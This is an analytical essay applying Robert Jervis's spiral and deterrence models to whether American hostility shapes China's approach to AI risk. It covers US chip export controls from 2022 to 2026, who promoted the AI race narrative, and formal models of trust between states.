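# Does American Hostility Shape How China Treats AI Risk? The Spiral and Deterrence Models Applied

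## The two models and the question they are asked about China

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two opposed accounts of how states come into conflict. The American political scientist Robert Jervis set them out in 1976, in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, threatening a state that only wants to be safe provokes the hostility that the threats were meant to prevent. In the deterrence model, a state that wants gains sees concessions as weakness and asks for more. Jervis had the Soviet Union in mind. He thought Americans at the time disagreed over whether to be firm or conciliatory with Moscow mainly because they disagreed about what Moscow wanted.

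People now have much the same argument about China and artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China are the two major AI powers, and many researchers fear that very capable AI systems could do catastrophic harm, including to the country that builds them. Some Americans argue that the United States must build fast because China is hostile, is racing, and will not slow down for safety. Others reply that such talk and policy push China to act in exactly that way. The two camps are choosing between Jervis's models, often without saying so.

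### The security dilemma

The spiral model rests on the older idea of the security dilemma, which the political theorist John Herz named in 1950. It is a situation in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts it with ordinary life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. A navy that a state builds to protect its shipping can also raid other countries' coasts. Jervis's 1976 book, as quoted in NonZero Newsletter, says that states that arm for defence "get too much and too little". They get too much because they can now attack, and too little because their neighbours arm in reply. No world government enforces promises between states, and a state that trusts its neighbour's current leaders still has to consider their successors.

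Jervis explains the logic with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if every man keeps his post, but any of them may run off after a rabbit, a worse meal that he can catch alone. Each hunter ranks the outcomes in the same order:

1. Everyone stays and they eat the stag.
2. He chases a rabbit while the others stay.
3. Everyone chases rabbits.
4. He stays while another man runs off, and he goes hungry.

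In the Stag Hunt, every hunter's first choice is to catch the stag together, but they can still fail because each will stay only if he expects the others to stay. In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, the top two outcomes are reversed, so a player most wants to cheat a partner who cooperates. He may then cheat out of greed as well as fear.

Jervis thought the main driver of the security dilemma was how much a state would lose by being the only one to cooperate. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. American officials disagreed about whether their country could when they considered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. The same disagreement has returned over artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than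 people. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if only the United States had superintelligence, Chinese security would be permanently undermined. That prediction may be wrong, but leaders act on the vulnerability they feel. If leaders in either capital believe the other's sole possession of superintelligence would have this effect, they will see holding back alone as ruinous.

### How each model runs

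A state's type, in the language of this debate, is which of two kinds of state it is. A security-seeking state competes because it feels threatened, and would accept mutual restraint if it felt safe. An expansionist state wants gains at others' expense even when it is safe. Outsiders can only estimate a rival's type, and each of Jervis's models describes what follows from one wrong estimate. A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, condenses his chapter into causal steps. The spiral goes roughly like this:

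1. State A threatens or punishes state B, and expects B to behave better as a result.
2. B wanted only safety. A thinks its own defensive motives are obvious, but B sees only the threat.
3. Frightened or angry, B arms in turn. It may also adopt wider aims, or become readier to use force for the aims it already had.
4. A takes this for unprovoked malice and concludes that its first punishment was too mild.
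5. A punishes harder and B hardens again, until two states with minor differences face each other in a crisis or a war.

The standard example of the spiral model is the lead-up to the First World War, particularly the naval race between Britain and Germany. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, Britain objected that such a fleet could only be an offensive weapon aimed at Britain. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey had a point, but the British often overlooked what was plain to the Germans, which was that Germany's colonies and trade would be at the mercy of the Royal Navy in any quarrel.

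The deterrence model starts from a concession:

1. A gives B something that B demanded, and expects B to be satisfied.
2. B wants gains, knows that it does, and supposes that A knows it too. It concludes that A gave way out of fear.
3. B makes new demands and backs them with threats.
4. A at last changes course and threatens to fight. B remembers the earlier concessions and takes the threat for a bluff.
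5. B goes too far, and the two states fight the war that A had hoped to avoid.

The deterrence model's example is Hitler. Britain and France made concessions to him through the 1930s, and when they finally stood firm, he misjudged them. Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception* that Hitler expected the two countries to fight in September 1939 but doubted that they would keep fighting after Poland fell. British statesmen thought their resolve was so obvious that they did little to explain it to him.

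Neither case fits its model as neatly as the textbooks suggest, and Jervis himself said so. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) thought that if British and French leaders had understood Hitler, they would have fought him earlier and on better terms, but they would still have had to fight him. In 1914, Europe's governments may have judged one another's intentions more or less correctly, and historians still disagree about whether Britain was right about Germany. The two wars are therefore best treated as names for two mechanisms.

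Some spirals happen without anyone making a mistake. *Three Types of Spirals*, by Stephen Van Evera, a scholar of the causes of war, describes one kind as a tragedy, in which a state knows that its weapons frighten others and regrets it, but sees no other way to be safe. The paper distinguishes tragedies from blunders, in which leaders wrongly believe that threats make others comply, or do not grasp what the other side cares about. Better information about Chinese thinking could therefore help American policymakers stop a spiral over AI only if it came from a blunder.

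### Why the same policy can help or harm

In these models, the effect of denying China an important technology depends on whether China is expansionist or seeks security. Washington has denied China such technology since October 2022 through its chip controls, which restrict access to advanced AI chips, chip-making tools and, since 2026, rented computing power abroad. If China is expansionist, denial withholds the means of expansion and shows that pressure will not work, and lifting it would be the concession that starts the deterrence sequence. If China seeks security, denial starts a spiral that lifting it might end.

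People who are unsure whether a rival is aggressive or peaceful often assume that building up strength is safe either way. Jervis recalls Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, arguing that the United States should build up arms if in doubt about the Soviets, because an aggressive Soviet Union would make them necessary and a peaceful one would mean only some wasted money. Perle's argument overlooks the possibility that the build-up frightens a peaceful rival. The argument that America should race on AI in case China is racing overlooks the same possibility. It would be just as wrong to assume that conciliation is safe, since an expansionist rival will take advantage of it.

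The MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists conditions that favour firmness or concession, and for China they conflict. Concessions to a strong state are riskier than concessions to a weak one, because a strong state is more likely to believe that its threats produced them. Concessions are also riskier when the thing conceded is cumulative, meaning that it helps the rival take more later. China is strong and computing power is highly cumulative, so both conditions favour firmness. But the handout also lists whether the rival sees itself as an aggressor and its own demands as illegitimate. A government that sincerely thinks it is defending itself will see firmness as an attack, which makes firmness more dangerous than concession.

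What a rival builds does not show whether it wants to dominate or fears domination. The deterrence model predicts that a China seeking dominance would make a large effort to develop advanced AI or buy missiles, and the spiral model predicts the same of a China that fears being dominated. Jervis (2001) argues more generally in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile acts can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss. He adds that if behaviour alone revealed the motive, governments would know when they were in a security dilemma and would try to get out of it.

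His example is the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba. On its face, the aim was to defend Cuba and even up the nuclear balance. Later research suggests that Nikita Khrushchev also had an offensive motive, which was to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin. But he cared about Berlin partly for defensive reasons, including a wish to prop up East Germany and to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Whether the decision counts as offensive or defensive therefore depends on how far back one traces the reasons for it. Jervis admits in *Psychology and Security* that over the years he gave different answers to whether the Cold War was a security dilemma, and he had far better archives than anyone has on Beijing.

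Correctly judging whether a state seeks security or expansion may not be enough. Jervis describes a deep security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but nothing either can offer would make the other feel safe. Conciliating a state in this position can be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. Anyone who concludes that China seeks security still has to show that American restraint could ease its fears.

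### What China wants and how seriously it takes the danger

People arguing about China and AI often conflate two questions. The first is about China's type, meaning whether it wants security or gains. The second is how seriously it takes AI risk, above all misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could mean that people lose control of a very capable one. This danger has no close parallel in Jervis's examples, because a misaligned AI, unlike a battleship, threatens its owner as well as the enemy.

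Seriousness about AI risk, as used here, is how far a government acts on the danger of AI catastrophe. It has four steps, in rising order of cost:

1. Statements: speeches, declarations and policy papers that name the danger.
2. Institutions: bodies with staff and a mandate to study the danger, test for it or talk to other governments about it.
3. Binding rules: legal duties that developers must meet, with penalties if they do not.
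4. Costly restraint: the government gives up or delays something it wants, such as a more capable system, because of the danger.

The order matters because a careless government can make statements as easily as a careful one. Restraint that requires a real sacrifice is a costly signal, an act that a state with bad intentions would have to give up too much to imitate, so it is evidence of the state's intentions. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS, records that the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The agreement is a statement that binds no developer in either country, though it will become an institution if officials keep meeting.

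A government can also rank high on the scale for one danger and low for another. Strict rules on political content or fake images are binding, but they don't address catastrophe. The scale applies to Washington as well as Beijing, and Washington has taken a step down from binding rules. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that President Trump began his term by rescinding President Biden's order, which had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies.

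Put type and seriousness together and there are four possible Chinas.

| | Serious about AI risk | Careless about AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking** | Competes out of fear, and has its own reasons to want limits on dangerous AI | Competes out of fear, and neglects safety through haste or disbelief |
| **Expansionist** | Wants to dominate, but is afraid of building something it cannot control | Wants to dominate, and discounts the danger |

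The United States could cooperate most easily with a China that seeks security and takes AI risk seriously. The main obstacle would be the fear of keeping a bargain that the other side breaks, so ways of verifying that both sides comply would help a great deal. American pressure could also do the most harm in this case, since it could frighten such a government into cutting corners on safety.

If China seeks security but is careless about AI risk, the remedy depends on the cause. If it is rushing because it feels threatened, it should slow down when the threat eases. If it simply doesn't believe the danger is real, evidence would help more than reassurance. A state with peaceful intentions can still misjudge risk. China intervened in the Korean War in 1950, after American troops moved towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had seen no danger of this,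 because he thought the Chinese understood that America was no threat to them.

An expansionist China could also fear losing control of AI, since ambition and caution often go together. Stalin approved the North Korean attack on the South in 1950, but it now seems that he did so only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. A government with large ambitions might likewise refuse to deploy a system it could not control, and a ruling party that guards its monopoly of power has an obvious motive to be careful. Washington could perhaps reach narrow agreements with such a government on loss of control while the two competed over everything else. The government's interest in safety would not prove that its aims were modest.

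Americans who argue for racing usually assume that China is expansionist and careless about AI risk. Such a China would give nothing in return for concessions. Firmness is the right response to its ambitions but only partly addresses the danger, because a threat of retaliation can deter an attack but not a laboratory accident.

### The feedback claim

The feedback claim is that US policy based on the assumption of a hostile, careless China helps make China hostile and careless. The claim has five links, and different evidence bears on each.

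1. *US assumption.* American officials assume that China is hostile, is racing and is careless about AI risk. The evidence is the policy record: strategies, speeches and testimony.
2. *US policy.* Because of that assumption they choose policies they would otherwise have rejected. The policy record bears on this too, especially the reasons officials gave at the time.
3. *Chinese threat perception.* Those policies make Chinese leaders feel more threatened. Surveys, experiments and official Chinese texts bear on this, and formal theory can show when a government ought to draw such a conclusion.
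4. *Chinese priorities.* Feeling threatened, Chinese leaders put speed and strength ahead of safety. Here the evidence is what Chinese texts say before and after American moves, which agencies in Beijing gain from hostility, what the government then does, and how China's nuclear forces grew in an earlier rivalry.
5. *US confirmation.* Americans take the result as proof that they were right about China. Experiments on how people read a rival bear on this, as does the policy record over several years.

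Several writers assert some version of the loop. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes cycles in which competitive rhetoric justifies the behaviour that creates insecurity. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* notes that when Sam Altman of OpenAI warns American officials about what Beijing would do with a lead in AI, the Chinese leadership can hear him too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* includes progress towards a global framework for AI safety among the things that would be lost. These are arguments about what could happen. Because a break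 at any link would stop the loop, showing that it has happened requires evidence for each one.

Some critics would dispute the spiral argument's first step, that American policy rests on an image of a hostile China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is not nearly suspicious enough. It points out that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, mentions China only twice, neither time in connection with Beijing's political aims. It also rejects as baseless the claim in the 2026 National Defense Strategy that a decent peace acceptable to China is possible. If the institute is right, American policy does not rest on a hostile image of China, so that image cannot be driving Beijing. But a plan can assume a race with China without mentioning China often, so the number of mentions does not settle the question.

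Fear would also not necessarily make China careless. A frightened Chinese government might hurry and drop its safeguards, but it might equally tighten control over its own developers because it worries about sabotage or about depending on systems it does not understand. American pressure could therefore make China more hostile without making it more careless, and the feedback claim holds only if pressure does both.

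To show that American hostility shapes how China treats AI risk, one would need evidence that Beijing would have behaved differently had Washington behaved differently. A visible spiral would not be enough. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor, and there was plenty of misperception. Jervis nonetheless declined to apply the spiral model, because Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its domination of China, and the exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed.

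Confirmation is the link with the longest history. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) held that decision-makers tend to fit new information to their existing beliefs, and that this is not always irrational, since no one can revise a whole world-view for every fact that doesn't fit. Churchill did this as much as Chamberlain, but his beliefs happened to be right. The Korean War shows how the habit can feed a spiral between the United States and China. American leaders were sure that China had no reason to fear their advance to the Yalu, so when Chinese troops crossed the river, they could explain it only by China's unremitting hostility to the United States. Friendly acts can also be taken as hostile. Jervis cites John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, who saw a threat in Khrushchev's arms cuts of the mid-1950s. An American official convinced that China is hostile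 could dismiss a new Chinese law on AI safety in the same way.

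## The policy record: what Washington assumed and did

American officials, executives and analysts describe China's approach to AI in three main ways. Some say China will race no matter what the United States does, and others say its talk of safety is a tactic. Both groups usually argue from the deterrence model. A third group thinks Beijing is cautious and open to agreement, which fits the spiral model.

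The belief that China will race whatever the United States does has been common under both parties. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a competitor, plainly China, that was "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership and willing to devote nearly limitless resources" to doing so (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, collects similar statements from company leaders. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, thinks either "we own AI or our adversaries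 China and Russia own AI". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise AGI's importance and that the free world's survival was at stake.

This belief goes further than the deterrence model, in which firmness can persuade a rival to stop. If China will race whatever happens, firmness can't persuade it to stop, and Washington can only take away the means to race. The belief also rules out the feedback claim in advance, because it assumes that American actions aren't what makes China race. Chinese plans and budgets might show that China is racing, but they can't establish that it would do so regardless of what the United States did.

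Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, adds an inducement in his 2024 proposal for an "entente". As Transformer describes it, a group of allied countries would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a stronger, AI-equipped military. The Chinese Communist Party could accept this offer only by giving up power, so even a China that wanted only security would probably see it as a threat.

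Dodge and Hochberg (2026), of the National Institute for Public Policy, firmly defend the view that China's safety talk is a tactic. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* gives two reasons why Beijing might want AI arms control. The first is that "Beijing intends to cheat" by letting Chinese companies ignore a treaty that American law would force American companies to follow. The second is that China is behind in AI models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

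The argument from China's lag doesn't depend on China being dishonest, since a government that was behind and sincerely afraid of AI would also want the leader to slow down. Dodge and Hochberg base the charge of cheating on China's record with trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. That history is a good reason to insist on verification, which they think is almost impossible. The same AI model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find nothing to count. If they are right, an agreement would be risky with any government that had a strong motive to cheat, including one that only felt threatened.

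Several China specialists doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a state-led drive for AGI would probably require.

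This is decent evidence against an all-out race, but weaker evidence of caution. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale would make little sense for them. If so, American controls may be causing part of what looks like restraint, and it could end when the shortage ends.

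Officials have also mixed these views. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan described the later Biden approach as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition", with deep diplomacy to prevent conflict. Biden's advisers evidently thought both that China was a determined rival and that a spiral was possible.

### Who promoted the race story

AI companies have often invoked competition with China when they wanted something from the government. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.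 When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

Defence contractors also used the story. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

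These cases show that companies used the story and had reason to, but not that they caused officials to believe it. Transformer's best evidence of influence is the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt and including many industry insiders. In 2021 it called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. But Transformer, citing WIRED, credits the 2022 chip controls to officials who had mostly come from research centres. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford before working for the commission. These officials seem to have worried about AGI itself and who would get it first.

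Companies also disagreed about the controls. Anthropic wanted them tighter, while Nvidia, which makes most of the chips they cover, called them "misguided". If the industry had invented the Chinese threat for profit, it would be unlikely to have chosen a policy that deprived its largest chip-maker of a major market. There is clearer evidence that companies used the threat to oppose regulation at home. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI".

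Transformer's account warrants some caution. Much of the article comes from a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it does not independently confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that Americans largely constructed the race story. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation also funded two of the think tanks that, according to the article, shaped Biden's policy.

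The usual reply is that the rivalry is real, regardless of who profits from talking about it. Dodge and Hochberg think that the United States and China want different world orders and that AI gives each more power to shape one. They cite Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan and Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool in a largely automated espionage campaign against about thirty targets, with roughly four successful intrusions. Transformer accepts that some people who describe AI as a race have legitimate concerns.

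Both sides can be right, because they are partly arguing about different things. China could be preparing to take Taiwan and spying on American companies without running a crash programme to build AGI, so evidence of the military rivalry is not evidence of an AGI race.

### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Before 2022 the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain key technologies. In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan dropped that aim and said that, for advanced logic and memory chips, the country must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible". He later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy had long assumed Beijing was running the same race a few steps behind and would keep depending on Western technology.

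Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, announced the first controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It required licences for advanced computing chips and for goods going to Chinese supercomputers. It said it would normally refuse to license equipment for Chinese-owned plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or comparably advanced memory. Americans also needed a licence to help such plants. Officials cited military uses, including weapons of mass destruction and faster battlefield decisions, and human rights abuses.

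The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so manufacturers could still sell China powerful chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. It also required a licence to sell restricted chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or parent in China. The stated concern was again military, particularly "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of putting civilian technology to military use.

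In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened export controls to limit China's ability to make its own advanced chips. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 types of chip-making equipment, three types of software tools and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy. The bureau also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the government's list of foreign companies and other bodies that need special licences. It said it wanted to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair the country's effort to build an independent chip industry.

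A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the aim was for AI everywhere to run "on American rails". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation.

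Trump's chip policy has moved in both directions. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed for China to stay within the 2023 limits. The requirement amounted to a ban, and the administration said it was worried that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

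In January 2026 the administration made it easier to sell China a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. A seller could ship at most half as many units of a chip to China as it shipped to American customers. It also had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. The bureau still said its purpose was to maintain American technological superiority. It meant the conditions to keep China's computing capability below America's, and evidently thought limited sales were compatible with that.

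On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again, this time on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. The new rule has three main parts:

- **Data centres.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the rules' measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the equivalent as about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, a small number by the standards of leading AI laboratories. Linked data centres count together.
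- **Five more countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.
- **The Diffusion Rule.** The administration formally rescinded it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this replaced its worldwide licensing requirement with narrower controls, and also removed its controls on exporting the weights of advanced AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work.

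The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from then to get a licence. The bureau said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

### Intentions or capability

Most official reasons for these controls concern what China could do with the chips. Better weapons and faster military planning would make China more dangerous whatever its leaders want now, so someone who thought China was a security-seeking state could still support keeping the best chips from its armed forces.

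The choice of target nevertheless reflects a view of China's intentions. Washington doesn't keep these chips from Britain, whose government could also use them for weapons. To treat China differently, American officials have to believe that it might become an enemy, though they needn't believe that it is expansionist. Some of them plainly believe more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 chip rule, attributes to China a "goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". In December 2024 the bureau went further and wrote that China's chip strategy threatened American values and served to stifle human rights.

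China's capabilities can justify wanting the controls under either model, but the controls are not equally wise under both, because they could still start a spiral if China seeks security. The aim of weakening China's own chip industry is the hardest to defend on military grounds alone, because most chips go into civilian products. Sullivan's September 2022 speech would not have reassured Beijing either. He said the controls on Russia had shown that export restrictions could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

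The first link in the feedback claim also does not easily explain why the policy changed so much, because belief in a hostile China is compatible with both denying it chips and selling them. Biden's officials did the first and Trump's have done the second, both in order to win the race. They seem to differ mainly over AGI. Transformer reports that important Biden officials came to think AGI was close and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first, which would make every advanced chip worth withholding. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If he is right, the United States loses less by selling chips and benefits from keeping China dependent on American suppliers.

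Diplomacy and money have also influenced export controls. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes a rule that had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by businesses on the government's lists. Washington suspended it for a year from November 2025 as part of trade talks with China. A year later, American officials suspected a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and the Treasury Secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to act against it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his Commerce Secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and added that relations with China were very good. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the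 National Security Council had written the November rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. These events don't suggest that the government was acting on a single, settled view of China.

Washington's stated case for the chip controls hardly relies on the claim that China is careless about AI risk. The bureau's announcements in 2022, 2023 and 2024 cite weapons, surveillance and American leadership, and don't suggest that China would build an AI system it could not control. The idea that China won't accept limits comes up mainly in arguments about American regulation. Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's AI order by saying that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The campaign against California's safety bill made the same argument.

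Washington's beliefs about China matter more for safety rules at home than for chip controls. Keeping powerful chips from a foreign military can make sense whatever that country thinks about safety, but the argument that safety rules put America at a disadvantage in the AI race depends on China not adopting similar ones. If Washington had believed that China wanted security and took AI risk seriously, it would probably still have kept its best chips from the Chinese military. But it would have had less reason to hold back China's civilian chip industry, and it could not have used one of its favourite arguments against domestic safety rules. It might have rejected those rules anyway, since many American companies and officials opposed them as a burden on innovation.

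## When pressure deters and when it provokes: formal theory

Whether pressure restrains a rival or provokes it depends on the rival's type, what the weapons can do, how much each side would lose by trusting wrongly, and how each side reads the other's past behaviour. Since the late 1970s, political scientists and economists have built models of Jervis's contrast that include these factors. The models can't be used to work out China's intentions, but they show how much trust an agreement on AI would need and how American pressure changes what Chinese behaviour reveals.

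### Attack, defence and telling them apart

In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that whether states can escape the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. When defence does, a state can offset each extra dollar a rival spends on arms with less than a dollar of its own, and it can wait safely if tension rises, whereas waiting is dangerous when attack has the advantage. The second is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a peaceful state can buy only the defensive kind, and its neighbours can see that it has done so.

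| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | Peaceful states still alarm one another, but all of them can usually be safe enough |
| **Weapons look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful and aggressors give warning, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states are safe and have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

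Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous case in his table, where attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures look alike. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded people that the attacker would win the next war too. Governments therefore sought allies early, reacted sharply to each other's arms budgets, and felt they had to mobilise first once war looked likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches, which would have threatened nobody. Mistaken beliefs about military technology can evidently drive a spiral too.

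Few weapons are purely defensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles seem to threaten only attackers, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Some measures are clearly defensive, though. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder to supply an invading army and also a Russian army advancing abroad. Jervis thought missiles on submarines were similarly defensive. They could destroy cities in retaliation, but in the 1970s they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were not much use against other submarines. Each superpower could therefore build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond.

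### How much trust cooperation needs

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a formal theory of trust between states in an article of 1997 and a book of 2005. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give a simplified version. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or compete. An expansionist state always competes. A security-seeking state ranks the four possible outcomes as in the Stag Hunt:

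- *a*: both cooperate.
- *b*: it competes while the other cooperates, so it exploits the other.
- *c*: both compete.
- *d*: it cooperates while the other competes, so the other exploits it.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is trustworthy, meaning that it seeks security and will cooperate. A state that cooperates can then expect *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*, and a state that competes can expect *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Cooperating is better when

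*p*(*a* − *b*) > (1 − *p*)(*c* − *d*)

which rearranges to

*p* > (*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. The term *c* − *d* is what a state loses by cooperating with a rival that turns out to compete. The term *a* − *b* is what it gains by cooperating with a trustworthy rival instead of exploiting it. Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 7, *c* is 4 and *d* is 2. Then *c* − *d* is 2, *a* − *b* is 3, and the threshold is 2/5, or 0.4. A state with these payoffs should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to be trustworthy.

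People often leave *a* out of their reasoning. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considers what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concludes that Britain should build. It omits the case in which neither builds. Alex Karp's claim that either America or its adversaries will own AI is narrower still, since it omits both the case in which everyone races and the case in which nobody does.

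Peace also requires each state to trust the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that peace can fail even when everyone knows that one state is harmless. If that state mistrusts its rival too much, it will compete, and the rival, expecting this, will compete too. Even complete Chinese confidence in America's good intentions would therefore not be enough for peace if Washington remained convinced that China was expansionist.

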